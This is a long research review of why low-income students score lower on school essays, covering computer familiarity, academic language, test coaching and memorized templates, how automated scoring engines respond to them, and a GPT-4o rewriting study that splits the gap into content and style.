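To check whether frequent computer use was only a sign of a school that teaches writing well, Tate and her co-authors compared the 2011 results with those from 2007, when students took the test on paper. They sorted students into three levels of computer use. Each step up went with a score about 0.17 standard deviations higher in 2011, but only 0.04 higher in 2007. If computer use had only been a sign of good teaching, it should have predicted the handwritten scores about as well as the typed ones.

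An earlier NAEP trial, in 2002, supports the same conclusion with a more direct test. In *Does it Matter if I Take My Writing Test on Computer?*, Horkay and Bennett found that familiarity with computers predicted students' online writing scores even after controlling for how well they wrote on paper. So two students who write equally well by hand may score differently on a computer if one is more used to computers. If paper tests measure the skill that matters, computer familiarity confounds the online scores.

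It is much less clear that computer experience explains the income gap. Students eligible for free or reduced-price lunch reported only slightly less school writing on computers than others did, with a correlation of −0.11. Tate also reports correlations with the writing score of −0.34 for lunch eligibility and 0.19 for computer use. These three numbers are enough to estimate the link between lunch eligibility and scores among students who use computers equally often:

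$$\frac{-0.34-(0.19)(-0.11)}{1-(-0.11)^2}\approx-0.32$$

Holding computer use constant reduces the link only from −0.34 to −0.32, or by about 5 percent. Typing skill may explain more of the link than this, because how often someone reports typing assignments is a poor measure of how well they type.

Another approach is to compare the gap on computer with the gap on paper. Among students of the same gender and race who used computers equally often, those eligible for subsidized lunch scored 0.40 points lower on paper in 2007 and 0.47 points lower on computer in 2011, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.96. The switch to computers could have widened the gap, but the test's content, the survey questions and the students also changed between those years.

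The 2002 trial compared paper and computer versions of the same assessment. Tate notes that the only difference between the formats that raised concerns about equity was that urban students did better on paper. The trial is therefore weak support at best for the idea that computers widen the income gap among eighth graders.

Younger children may be more affected by writing on a computer. *Highlights of Performance of Fourth-Grade Students* (White, Kim and colleagues, 2015) describes a 2012 pilot in which NAEP gave fourth graders laptops and two 30-minute writing tasks. The children averaged 110 words, compared with 159 in a paper pilot two years earlier. Eighth graders wrote more on computer, averaging 300 words compared with 155 on paper.

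On the tasks that both fourth-grade pilots used, high-performing children scored better on the computer than on paper, while low-performing children did not benefit. White and colleagues conclude that the computer may have widened the gap between strong and weak writers. They did not report how the computer affected the gap between income groups. About 94 percent of the high performers had internet at home, compared with 52 percent of the low performers, and children eligible for subsidized lunch were more likely to have no internet at home.

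Typing speed doesn't set a simple limit on how much students write. In a separate 2011 study, fourth graders typed about 12 words a minute and eighth graders about 30. At those speeds they could have typed 360 and 900 words in half an hour, around three times as many as they wrote. The invented students Anna and Beth typed without stopping, but real students spend most of the time thinking, rereading and looking for words.

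White and colleagues suggest that slow typing takes up attention, so a child who has to hunt for each letter has less left for choosing a better word or adding evidence. If that is right, poor typing could make an essay worse as well as shorter, and an engine that ignored length would still give it a lower score.

The 2011 test's designers wanted it to reflect how students write today, with word processors and the usual editing tools, so they treated composing on a keyboard as part of the skill. A state that only wants to know whether fourth graders can support an opinion has more reason to treat typing as a confound.

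The influence of home computers may also have faded since these tests. In 2011 few middle schools had many computers, and students usually had to use them in a lab. Tate and Warschauer (2022), in *Access, Digital Writing, and Achievement*, followed two large school districts from 2014 to 2017 as they bought far more devices. Devices per student predicted how many minutes students spent writing in Google Docs in the first two years but not in the third. There were no newer national results to check this against, because NAEP's 2017 writing test had measurement problems and its results were still unpublished in 2022.

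### Time on task

Students who stop early or spend long stretches without writing also produce short essays. The NAEP data give a rough idea of how much of the income gap is associated with how much students write.

Tate compared students of the same gender, race, parental education, English learner status and disability status who used computers equally often. Those eligible for subsidized lunch scored 0.32 points lower. In a separate analysis with nearly the same controls, Tate also compared students who had written the same number of words and pressed the same number of keys, and the difference fell to 0.18 points. The amount that students wrote and typed can account statistically for a little under half of the 0.32-point gap.

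Getting low-income students to write more would not necessarily close half the gap. A student may write little because they have little to say, and in that case the short essay results from weaker skill. Controlling for length then removes part of the real difference in writing. The remaining 0.18 points must come from something other than length, such as better arguments, more accurate language or readers' biases.

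Tate also grouped students by how they used the keyboard and mouse. The lowest-scoring group, about a tenth of the students, pressed far fewer keys than average but used bold type, highlighting and the text-to-speech tool more. Their average score was −0.73 on a scale where the overall average was close to zero, and 63 percent were eligible for subsidized lunch. Another group, about 8 percent of students, used the delete key far more than anyone else. They scored above average, and 33 percent were eligible.

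Among other explanations, Tate suggests that the weakest group might have been distracted by the unfamiliar screen, or might have run out of things to write and started playing with the formatting. Distraction would make the test partly responsible for the low scores, while running out of things to write would point to weaker writing or less knowledge of the topic.

Recording the time of each keypress could help separate these explanations. Slow typing would appear as long gaps between letters within a word, while someone who finished early would type at normal speed and then stop. The total number of keypresses can't separate them, because a low total could come from slow typing, long pauses or an early finish.

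### Academic language

Some children grow up hearing and reading English that resembles school writing. Kunievsky and Pertusi suggest that these children learn the conventions of school writing more easily, while others have to translate their ideas from the English they speak at home.

The differences between the groups fit this explanation in one respect. Apart from length, the groups differ most in nominalizations, which are much more common in academic writing than in conversation. One student might write that people "should decide for themselves", while another writes about "the importance of personal choice". Both students know the words, but the second is more used to putting ideas in that form. If low-income students simply knew fewer words, the groups would probably differ more in variety of vocabulary. The measure of variety counts repetition, though, so it could miss a difference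 in how rare or precise the words are.

PERSUADE has no information about the language students hear or read at home, so researchers can't use it to test this explanation directly. The score gap is 0.24 points in grade 6 and about twice that from grade 8 onward. But all the sixth graders answered the same prompt, based on a short article called "A Cowboy Who Rode the Waves", so their smaller gap could come from that prompt as easily as from their age. The wider gap in later grades therefore isn't clear evidence that school writing increasingly demands a style some students haven't learned.

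Using academic language is partly a writing skill. The PERSUADE rubric gives credit for skillful use of language, and a student who can choose an exact word or make a clear general statement is a better writer by that standard. But the rubric does not require nominalizations. "The implementation of a prohibition on phones" is no better than "banning phones", yet an engine that rewards average word length would give it more credit because its words are longer. With such an engine, familiarity with academic style can raise a score without improving the writing. A comparison of averages alone cannot show how much of the score gap comes from expression rather than ideas.

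### Writing instruction

Of the possible explanations, teaching most clearly affects scores by changing students' writing skill, so a score gap that comes from it is not a measurement error. Tate and Warschauer cite studies in which extra time for writing instruction improved students' writing. They also report that American schools give it little time. An expert panel convened by the federal Department of Education recommended an hour a day, half for instruction and half for practice, but in the most recent national study of middle and high schools, students spent less than 30 minutes a day writing across all their subjects.

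When schools teach so little writing, help from families could matter more. Parents who can afford tutors, or who have the time and education to comment on a draft, can make up for some of what schools leave out.

Schools may also differ. In one of the two districts that Tate and Warschauer studied, 87 percent of students qualified for subsidized lunch and the annual budget was about $8,800 per student. In the other, fewer than half qualified and the budget was about $11,500 per student. Two districts in different states can't show that poorer students generally get less teaching, and a larger budget doesn't necessarily mean more time for writing.

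Their data on practice suggest that disadvantaged students don't always write less at school. Boys and English learners spent fewer minutes writing in Google Docs than girls and fluent speakers did, but students of color tended to spend more time on it than White students. The minutes don't measure the quality of the teaching or feedback students received.

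## Does coaching raise machine scores, and who gets it?

Coaching is preparation for a particular test or application, such as a course, a private tutor or a taught essay plan. It could widen the income gap in machine scores if it changes the features of students' essays, those changes raise scores, and higher-income families buy more or better coaching. Some evidence supports each condition, but it comes from different tests and students. No published study appears to have measured family income, coaching and machine scores for the same people.

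What the coaching teaches also matters. Jacobs (1964), in *Effects of Coaching on the College Board English Composition Test*, warned that coaching might raise scores without improving the skill being tested, or might improve that skill only temporarily. Students learn some writing when a tutor shows them how to support a claim, but they learn only what a high-scoring essay looks like when the tutor gives them an introduction to memorize.

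### A nine-hour course for college freshmen

The best evidence on coached writing comes from an experiment in *Use of Writing Samples on Standardized Tests*. Hardison and Sackett (2008) randomly assigned college freshmen to nine hours of coaching in rules for writing test essays or to a control group. Everyone wrote a test essay on the first day, then another test essay and an essay in a different genre on the last day.

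The coached students scored higher on the final test essay than control students who had started at the same level, and the size of the advantage depended on that starting level. They also did better in the other genre, after Hardison and Sackett controlled for first-day scores and for scores on the ACT, a college admission test.

At its 2006 annual meeting, the College Board described what appears to be the same experiment. According to Inside Higher Ed, six graduate students had signed up for commercial coaching services and built the course from what they learned there. Students who did poorly on the first essay gained an average of 3 points on the SAT essay's 12-point scale, which adds two human readers' scores of 1 to 6.

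A gain of 3 points is large, equal to 1.5 points from each reader. But people who do badly on one essay tend to do better on the next even without help, because some of them were having a bad day. If the 3 points are a before-and-after difference, the course accounts for only part of them.

The better results in another genre suggest that students learned something about writing in general. Wayne Camara, the College Board's head of research, called this kind of coaching "not a bad thing" and said public schools could offer it too. Robert Schaeffer of FairTest, a group that criticizes standardized tests, replied that colleges can't tell whether an applicant's score reflects intensive coaching or no preparation.

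Human readers scored the SAT essay, so these results can't show what a scoring engine would have given the coached students.

### Memorized templates

Coaching for English proficiency tests often includes templates, which are memorized passages with blanks for the topic. Zhang, Zhang and Gao surveyed 187 Chinese students at an American university for *The "secrets" of English private tutoring in China* (2023). About 89 percent had taken tutoring for the writing sections of overseas tests such as TOEFL, for an average of 52 hours. Of those, 62 percent said their teachers provided templates. But 58 percent also wrote essays in class and 51 percent got detailed feedback, so many courses taught writing as well as templates. A few included typing practice.

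Of the students surveyed, 86 percent said the tutoring helped them prepare for the tests, but only about half found it useful for organization, logic or vocabulary. One student, Cathy, said she couldn't write more than 100 words before she started. Over 32 weeks and 192 hours, her tutor taught her to plan an argument and use new words in her own sentences. The survey did not compare test scores, and everyone in it had already got into a university, so it can't show how much the tutoring helped.

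In *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025) reproduce a template they found online. Its first sentence includes the phrase "a colossal upsurge in the number of people believing that", followed by a blank. The template has four blanks and about 225 fixed words. The Pearson Test of English (PTE) uses software to score essays, which should be 200 to 300 words long, so a test taker could reach the minimum with memorized text alone. The fixed words average about 4.6 letters, longer than the average word in either income group's PERSUADE essays.

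The invented four-feature engine that gave Beth's 350-word essay a 4 shows how memorized text could raise a score. Suppose Beth learns 100 words of error-free linking phrases and spreads them over the eight parts of her essay. The average part grows from 43.75 to 56.25 words. Her 14 errors are still there, but they now amount to 3.1 per 100 words instead of 4. The change in her score is

$$2\left(0.30\times\frac{12.5}{26.3}+0.20\times\frac{0.89}{3.81}\right)\approx0.29+0.09=0.38$$

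Her score rises from 4.16 to 4.54, which rounds to 5. She has added no argument and corrected no mistakes.

### How real engines respond

Researchers can test a real engine by altering essays and scoring them again. Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), in *Systems and methods for evaluating susceptibility of automated scoring engines to gaming*, a patent that belongs to ETS, describe a way to do this. They apply a change $m$ to each of $N$ essays and calculate the average rise in score:

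$$\Gamma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\text{Score}(m(R_i))-\text{Score}(R_i)\big]$$

Here $R_i$ is the original essay and $m(R_i)$ is the altered one. The experiment used three engines and essays from ten prompts. The alterations, made alone or in combination, were repeating the whole essay once or twice, adding as many as 30 words from the question, and adding as many as 30 academic words.

For four of the ten prompts, the most effective combination raised one engine's scores by more than a point on average. The other two engines were less vulnerable. Repetition alone, with two extra copies of the essay, raised the weakest engine's scores by only 0.18 points. The larger figures are worst cases, because the researchers picked the best of more than 50 combinations for each prompt. Few students could find the best combination by trial and error, although a coaching company that sees many clients'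 scores might come closer.

Substituting rarer words seems to help less. Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014), in *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*, replaced 5 percent of the words in essays with longer, less common ones, and scores rose only modestly. But that is ten words in a 200-word essay, far fewer than a template supplies.

There is also evidence from real test takers. Brent Bridgeman, Catherine Trapani and Yigal Attali compared human and e-rater scores on the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, in a chapter published alongside ETS's *E-rater® as a Quality Control on Human Scores*. On the task that asks for an opinion on a general issue, test takers from mainland China averaged 3.29 out of 6 from human readers but 3.74 from e-rater. For most other countries the differences were trivial. Essays from 2009 and 2010 showed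 the same pattern:

| Where the test taker sat the GRE | Essays | Human average | e-rater average | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | 0.68 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | 0.09 |
| Japan | 303 | 3.18 | 3.16 | −0.02 |
| Korea | 1,008 | 2.81 | 2.84 | 0.02 |
| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |

Human readers gave test takers in mainland China lower scores than those in Japan, but e-rater put them well ahead. The Chinese language is an unlikely explanation, because test takers in Taiwan also speak it. Bridgeman and his co-authors suspected that the cause was coaching schools in mainland China that encourage students to memorize large chunks of generic, grammatical text. As support, they found a smaller difference on the GRE's other task, which asks test takers to critique a particular argument and leaves less room for such text.

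The essays' features partly fit this explanation. Test takers in mainland China wrote longer essays than other test takers, with higher scores for organization and vocabulary but more language errors. Expert readers then rescored the essays on which e-rater and human raters had disagreed most. Their reviews suggested that e-rater weighted length too heavily and errors too lightly. But the ETS researchers did not know who had taken a course, so ordinary schooling in mainland China could also have produced some of the difference.

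Human readers may be harder to fool with memorized text. In *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) used a program to search more than 200,000 GRE essays for "shell language", meaning generic text that frames an argument without adding to it. They selected some for rescoring and found no evidence that shell language had affected the original scores. Those scores came from human readers, with e-rater at most as a check, so the result doesn't conflict with the evidence that e-rater gave too much credit to memorized text.

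Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, offer a reason for the difference. Because e-rater adds up weighted features, a long essay can make up for weak language. Human readers seemed to apply conditional rules instead. One such rule might be that an essay with no ideas of its own can't score above 3, however long it is. In a passage quoted in *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, a post on the teachers' blog TOEFL Resources, Ramineni and Williamson add that ETS trained GRE readers, but not the engine, to treat shell text neutrally and look for original ideas beyond it.

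The GRE's scoring rules limited the harm from inaccurate e-rater scores. If e-rater and the first reader disagreed by enough, the essay went to another reader, and e-rater's score never counted toward the reported score.

Machine scores do count on the PTE. *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024) explains that Pearson added a template detector in 2022. If the detector finds strong enough evidence of memorized text, the essay gets a zero. Templates are hard for people to judge too, and two human raters agreed on only 1,530 of 2,000 essays. According to Samant and colleagues, raters who first see a template often give the writer the benefit of the doubt and recognize it only after seeing it again.

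Samant and colleagues tested a template detector on 106 essays. It caught 32 of the 55 people had labeled as heavily templated and wrongly flagged none of the others. In live use, each new version caught more templates at first, then fewer over the following months as websites and influencers recommended new templates. Online advice also became more useful, with videos increasingly telling test takers that a template alone would not earn a high score and that they had to address the question in correct English. Coaches evidently respond to what they believe earns credit from the engine, so a better engine may lead them to teach more writing.

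Coaches can also be wrong about how the scoring engine works. Hughes and Clesham report that some PTE candidates tried to imitate a British accent or speak like a robot because someone had told them the software would score it higher. Such advice changes what test takers do but may not raise their scores.

Most of this evidence comes from engines that predate LLM graders. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) notes that automated systems have often matched trained raters but were still vulnerable to features unrelated to the skill being tested. A template that raised e-rater's scores in 2010 might not work on an LLM grader, which could have weaknesses of its own.

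### Who gets coaching

The most detailed American figures on income date from 1992. Buchmann, Condron and Roscigno (2010), in *Shadow Education, American Style*, analyzed a national survey of 8,150 high school seniors from that year who had taken or planned to take the SAT or ACT. About 27 percent did nothing to prepare, and 40 percent used only books, videos or software. The most intensive preparation was a course at their high school for 15 percent, a private course for 11 percent and a private tutor for 7 percent. By 2007, the Princeton Review charged $1,000 to $1,200 for a classroom course and $1,500 to $6,900 for private tutoring.

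The table gives the odds of using each kind of preparation rather than none, relative to a comparison group. A value of 1 means no difference. Values in parentheses could easily have arisen by chance.

| Comparison | High school course | Private course | Private tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family income one standard deviation higher | (1.13) | 1.28 | 1.55 |
| Black students compared with White students | 2.13 | 2.30 | 3.33 |
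| Hispanic students compared with White students | (1.33) | (1.36) | 1.91 |
| Asian students compared with White students | (1.36) | 2.17 | (1.69) |

Students from higher-income families were more likely to use the two expensive kinds of preparation. The odds of having a private tutor rather than no preparation were 55 percent higher for each standard deviation increase in family income. This probably understates the total difference between income groups, because Buchmann and colleagues adjusted for whether parents encouraged preparation and how much they had saved for college, and both may depend partly on income.

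Black students used courses and tutors considerably more than White students with similar incomes, parental education and earlier achievement. Buchmann and colleagues suggest that many Black families knew the SAT had been a barrier to college and prepared accordingly. With preparation held constant, the gap between Black and White students' SAT scores grew from about 40 points to 44. Preparation seems to have narrowed the racial gap slightly, even though it added to the income gap. Students with lower earlier achievement also tended to prepare more, so some families were buying help for a child who was behind.

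Culture and expectations matter as well as money. In a later national survey of students who were high school sophomores in 2002, Soo-yong Byun and Hyunjoon Park found that East Asian Americans were the most likely to take commercial SAT courses and benefited most from them, according to Penn Today's *Penn collaborative study shows how shadow education affects academic success*. *Presumed Competent* (2024), a review of research on Asian Americans, cites evidence that their families spend more on academic enrichment than White families of similar socioeconomic status.

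In China, access to tutoring is closely related to social background. *Does education finance reduce the inequality of educational results?* (2022) reports that 60 percent of seventh and ninth graders with non-rural household registration had tutoring outside school, compared with 34 percent of those with rural registration. These figures cover tutoring in general and don't measure income directly.

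There is less evidence about the quality of the coaching families buy. Most surveys record that a student took a course, but not what the teacher taught. A student whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed said one-to-one tutoring could cost $100 an hour, which was "totally beyond my parents' budget". Large classes were cheaper but left less time for comments on each student's writing. Templates are easy to find online. The coaching most narrowly aimed at a scoring engine may therefore be the cheapest, while lower-income families are more likely to miss out on individual feedback.

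### How much coaching could add to the gap

Average SAT gains from coaching are small. On the test's scale of 400 to 1600, Buchmann and colleagues found that a high school course was associated with about 26 more points than no preparation, a private course with 30, and a private tutor with 37, after adjusting for students' backgrounds and earlier achievement. Books, videos and software had no clear effect. The students were not randomly assigned, so unmeasured differences such as motivation could account for some of these gains.

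Tutors often report much larger gains. In *SAT Coaching* (jefftk, 2014), one tutor puts the gain at 60 to 100 points in math and 50 to 70 in verbal after twelve 90-minute sessions. Such before-and-after figures don't show how much coaching adds, because scores usually rise on a retake even without coaching.

*Time and Method in Coaching for the SAT* (1980), a review of earlier studies, found that more hours of coaching went with higher scores, but each additional hour went with a smaller gain. If going from 10 hours to 20 added 10 points, for example, the next 10 points might take another 20 hours. Families who can pay for very long courses may therefore gain only a little more than families who can afford short ones.

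A small gain can still matter to an applicant. Buchmann and colleagues cite a survey of 130 colleges in which more than a third agreed that 20 extra points on the SAT's math section would significantly improve a student's chance of admission. But coaching explained little of the income gap in scores. Among otherwise similar students, those whose family income was one standard deviation higher scored 15.7 points higher on average. Taking preparation into account reduced this gap by about 13 percent, to 13.7 points.

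These SAT scores came from multiple-choice questions, so they can't be applied directly to essays. The arithmetic of a group gap is the same, though. If $p$ is the share of a group that gets coaching and $g$ is the average gain for those who get it, then coaching adds this much to the gap between higher-income ($H$) and low-income ($L$) students:

$$p_H\,g_H-p_L\,g_L$$

Suppose 30 percent of higher-income students and 10 percent of low-income students get coaching that raises their essay scores by half a point on a six-point scale. In this invented example, coaching would add 0.10 points to the income gap, or about 15 percent of the 0.67-point gap in PERSUADE. The gap would also grow by 0.10 points if 20 percent of each group got coaching, but it raised scores by 0.8 points for higher-income students and 0.3 points for low-income students. For the SAT, at least, Buchmann and colleagues found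 no sign that gains from coaching differed by income.

Coaching could account for much more of the gap if everyone gained as much as the weak writers in the College Board's account. If 30 percent of higher-income students and 10 percent of low-income students were coached, and each gained 1.5 points on the six-point scale, coaching would add 0.30 points to the gap. Such large gains for everyone are unlikely, because the students who made them started with low scores, and low-income students are more likely to start with low scores. If both groups had the same access to such a course, it would probably narrow the gap.

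These calculations can't distinguish better writing from memorized form. A testing program could begin to do that by asking test takers about their family income and preparation, then having both human readers and an engine score their essays. If coached students got higher machine scores than uncoached students with the same human scores, the engine would be giving them credit that human readers did not.

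## Is the income gap in scores about what students say or how they say it?

The income gap in scores comes mostly from what students say, according to Kunievsky and Pertusi. They estimate that 69 percent of the gap in PERSUADE, the open collection of school essays, comes from content and 26 percent from style. The other 5 percent comes from differences in how the two groups' essays are scored. To get these figures, they had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI language model, rewrite each essay in several styles, and then predicted the score human readers would have given each version. The content share is probably too high, because the method counts anything the rewriting leaves unchanged as content, including the question the student answered and probably much of the essay's length.

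Having people grade content by itself would be simpler, but they find it hard to do consistently. PERSUADE includes human ratings of how effective each claim or piece of evidence is. Ormerod (2025), in *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems*, left these ratings out of a scoring model because the raters agreed poorly (kappa = 0.32).

### How rewriting separates content from style

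The method assumes that an essay's score is the value of its content plus the value of its style, so good wording adds the same amount to a strong argument as to a weak one. Scoring several versions of the same essay, with only the style changed, can separate the two parts. A single score isn't enough, because a 4 could mean good ideas in clumsy prose or thin ideas in elegant prose.

GPT-4o wrote six versions of each essay, one for each level of the SAT rubric. The level 1 instructions were to use extremely limited vocabulary and make constant errors, and the level 6 instructions were to use precise, varied vocabulary and make almost no errors. At every level, the model had to keep the thesis, arguments and examples and add no new ones. One student wrote that students should decide "stuff relating to the project" for themselves. In the level 1 version, students "should pick things about the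 project by themself", and in the level 6 version they "make decisions about their own work".

Kunievsky and Pertusi scored the rewrites with two scoring engines rather than human readers. They trained one engine on the human scores of low-income students' original essays and the other on those of higher-income students' essays. Each engine combined 396 small decision trees. The inputs were the 355 style measures, an embedding of the essay from the language model BERT, the prompt and some characteristics of the student. The engines accounted for 74 percent of the variation in low-income students' scores and 76 percent in higher-income students'.

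The predicted score of essay $i$ rewritten at level $k$ is

$$s_{ik}=c_i+\lambda_k+u_{ik}$$

where $c_i$ is the value of the essay's content, $\lambda_k$ is the value of the level $k$ style, and $u_{ik}$ is an error that averages zero. Averaging over the six rewrites gives

$$\bar s_i=c_i+\bar\lambda+\bar u_i$$

The average style value, $\bar\lambda$, is the same for every essay, so it cancels when we subtract the low-income group's average from the higher-income group's. The errors average out over thousands of essays, which leaves the difference in content.

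Let $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_L$ be the two groups' averages for the rewrites, and $o_H$ and $o_L$ their averages for the original essays, all predicted by the engine trained on higher-income students. Let $o'_L$ be the average that the other engine gives the low-income originals. The three parts of the gap are

$$\text{content}=\bar s_H-\bar s_L$$

$$\text{style}=(o_H-\bar s_H)-(o_L-\bar s_L)$$

$$\text{scoring}=o_L-o'_L$$

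They add up to $o_H-o'_L$, the whole predicted gap. It is 0.663 points, slightly less than the actual gap of 0.669.

| Essays | Gap in points | Content | Style | Scoring | Style's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.663 | 0.456 | 0.173 | 0.034 | 26% |
| Grade 6 | 0.238 | 0.163 | 0.070 | 0.005 | 29% |
| Grade 8 | 0.577 | 0.386 | 0.157 | 0.034 | 27% |
| Grade 10 | 0.518 | 0.316 | 0.161 | 0.041 | 31% |
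| Grade 11 | 0.484 | 0.248 | 0.204 | 0.032 | 42% |

Style's share of the income gap rises from 29 percent in grade 6 to 42 percent in grade 11. The grade 6 figure is imprecise and could easily be anywhere from 17 to 42 percent, but the increase between grades 8 and 11 is too large to be chance. Most of that increase comes from the content gap, which shrinks by 0.14 points while the style gap grows by 0.05. Kunievsky and Pertusi suggest that older students' styles diverge as some master the style that schools reward, or that readers care more about style in higher grades. The choice of prompts might also contribute, because style's share ranges from 26 percent on one prompt to 46 percent on another. It tends to be higher when students have no article to read first, perhaps because readers then agree less on what a complete answer contains and give style more weight.

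The scoring part is small, though on a prompt about exploring Venus it was 0.14 points, more than a fifth of the gap. Human readers could be more biased than it suggests, because it measures only whether the same text earns a different score depending on which group's essays the engine learned from. If readers undervalue informal English in everyone's essays, both engines will learn to do the same, and the points low-income students lose will be counted under style. The scoring part could also reflect real differences in quality that the engines' inputs don't capture.

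### How stable the estimate is

The result doesn't depend much on which rewrites are used. Content's share stayed between 67 and 71 percent when Kunievsky and Pertusi kept only rewrites close to the essay's own level, kept only levels 1, 2, 5 and 6, or dropped level 1. It was 76 percent when they replaced the six levels with a plain request to rewrite the essay. The shares were also similar for boys and girls and for White and non-White students.

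The researchers also tested the assumption that a change of style affects predicted scores equally in both groups. Moving from a lower level to a higher one raised predicted scores by several tenths of a point to well over a point. The increases were nearly the same in both groups, differing by about a tenth of their size. This supports the assumption for features that GPT-4o changed. The test can't detect a feature that GPT-4o left unchanged in all six versions, because that feature would keep the groups equally far apart at every level.

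Kunievsky and Pertusi call the decomposition descriptive, not causal. Students with stronger content also tended to have better style, with a correlation of 0.38 among higher-income students and 0.19 among low-income ones. A program that taught low-income students to argue better would probably improve their style too, so its effect on the gap could be larger or smaller than the content share suggests.

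### What gets counted as content

Length is the most important feature that the rewrites may preserve. Word count is one of the paper's style measures, but Kunievsky and Pertusi told GPT-4o not to add or remove ideas, so a long essay should produce long rewrites. They don't report how long the rewrites were. In their one published example, the original paragraph has 86 words and the rewritten versions have 74 to 85.

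*CLEAR* (2025) found that when other language models rewrote argumentative texts, they shortened most collections by 5 to 37 percent on average but lengthened a collection of very short texts by about 40 percent. If GPT-4o shortened every essay by the same percentage, higher-income students' rewrites would still be 22 percent longer than low-income students'. But if it condensed long essays more than short ones, some of the length gap would be counted as style rather than content.

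Anna and Beth, the invented students, make the same argument in 600 and 350 words. The simplified four-feature engine scored Anna's essay 0.7 points higher, entirely because it was longer. If all six rewrites of each essay kept its length, Anna's average would stay 0.7 points higher, and the method would attribute this gap to content even though the arguments are the same.

The effect could be large. The two groups' essays average 451 and 368 words. In the formula that Rangel and Davalos fitted to human scores, that difference is worth 1.39 × ln(451/368), or about 0.28 points, which is more than half of the 0.456 points the decomposition assigns to content. The comparison is rough, because the formula comes from a separate analysis and long essays often contain more evidence. But the decomposition can't separate length added by new reasons from length added by repeated ones.

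The prompt also counts as content, because the engines take it as an input and rewriting an essay doesn't change it. The two income groups answered the prompts in different proportions. Within each of the 12 prompts, content's share of the gap was below the overall 69 percent. When the prompts are weighted by their number of essays, the average gap is 0.47 points, of which content makes up 0.28 (about 59 percent) and style 0.16 (about 34 percent).

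The overall gap is 0.19 points larger than this average, and the method attributed 0.18 of the 0.19 points to content. Part of that 0.18 may reflect real differences in argument, because higher-income students in PERSUADE were older on average. Comparing students who answered the same prompt still gives a better idea of how income relates to writing.

The students' characteristics are also inputs that rewriting doesn't change. If one of them helped predict scores and differed between the groups, its effect would count as content. Race, an obvious candidate, probably doesn't explain the result, because content's share of the gap was 68 percent among White students and 71 percent among all others.

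### Can the engines recognize a good argument?

The engines had little information about arguments beyond what the style measures already supplied. For higher-income students, the style measures alone explained 75 percent of the variation in scores and the BERT embedding alone explained 66 percent. Together they explained 76.4 percent. The share of the embedding's explanatory power that the style measures could replace is

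$$\frac{0.75+0.66-0.764}{0.66}\approx0.98$$

Kunievsky and Pertusi treat the embedding as a measure of content, although they acknowledge that it also contains information about style. The 98 percent overlap doesn't by itself invalidate the decomposition, because the rewrites, not the input labels, determine what counts as style. But it makes the word "content" less certain. An engine could give a rewritten essay a high score because it is still long and has clear links between sentences, whether or not its argument is sound.

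The embedding also omits the end of long essays. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Kunievsky and Pertusi cut off the rest. If words average 1.2 tokens, the cutoff comes after about 430 words. Higher-income students' essays average 451 words, and Ormerod reports an average of 611 for grade 11. *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment*, a 2026 paper on a related set of essays, warns that such a cutoff may affect the best essays most, because they tend to be longer.

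Cutting essays short has little effect on agreement with human readers. Ormerod and Kehat (2025), in *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models*, compared engines on essays drawn largely from PERSUADE. One with a limit of 512 tokens reached a QWK of 0.790, and one that accepts about eight times as many reached 0.798. They still consider the cutoff a serious flaw, because an engine can hardly judge an essay's organization without its ending. In the decomposition, a strong final argument that is cut off can affect the predicted score only through the style measures.

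### Do the rewrites keep the student's argument?

The decomposition also requires that GPT-4o's rewrites not change the argument. Kunievsky and Pertusi had GPT-4o check its own rewrites against the originals and discarded those it flagged, which were between 0.2 and 4 percent of the rewrites, depending on the level.

These low rates are reassuring only if the checker detects small changes in meaning. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, made one change in each of 80 passages, such as turning "some streams" into "all streams", and asked four language models whether the meaning was still the same. When the rest of the passage was unchanged, the models wrongly approved between 0 and 45 percent of the altered passages. When one of the four had reworded the surrounding text, they wrongly approved between 23 and 79 percent.

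A short checklist of what to compare, such as how certain or general each claim was, greatly reduced these errors. The instructions for GPT-4o's check had no such list. But Kaliutau didn't test GPT-4o and planted the changes deliberately, so the experiment can't show how often the rewritten student essays changed a claim.

People may be stricter about whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four researchers judged 82 percent of 282 rewritten academic claims consistent with the originals. They often disagreed (kappa of 0.25), so even people don't apply a clear standard for whether two texts mean the same thing.

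The published example from PERSUADE contains a small change of this kind. The student wrote that teacher-designed projects would let students learn over the summer. The level 6 rewrite says the projects would provide a "structured opportunity" to learn, which adds a reason for the other side that the student never mentioned.

Language models can also make larger changes that alter an essay's argument. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked three newer models to edit 86 university students' essays about self-driving cars. One student argued that America wasn't ready for them because the benefits didn't outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked only to fix the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits, which reversed the student's reason but kept the conclusion.

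On average, the models' edits changed the essays much more than the students' own revisions did. But Abdulhai and colleagues measured this change with embeddings, which reflect style as well as meaning, and the models had received expert feedback on each draft, which could have encouraged larger edits. Rewriting seems to preserve broader aspects of meaning better. When a small Llama model polished messages in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026), the topic and sentiment signals remained almost intact, while about a third of the politeness signal was lost.

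Unintended changes matter less if they affect both groups equally. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typing errors, even when asked to change something else. They therefore rewrite each text twice and compare the two rewrites, so that both contain the same side effects. Kunievsky and Pertusi's estimate of content is similarly protected because it compares rewrites with rewrites. Their estimate of style compares originals with rewrites, so it depends on the side effects being equal in the two groups.

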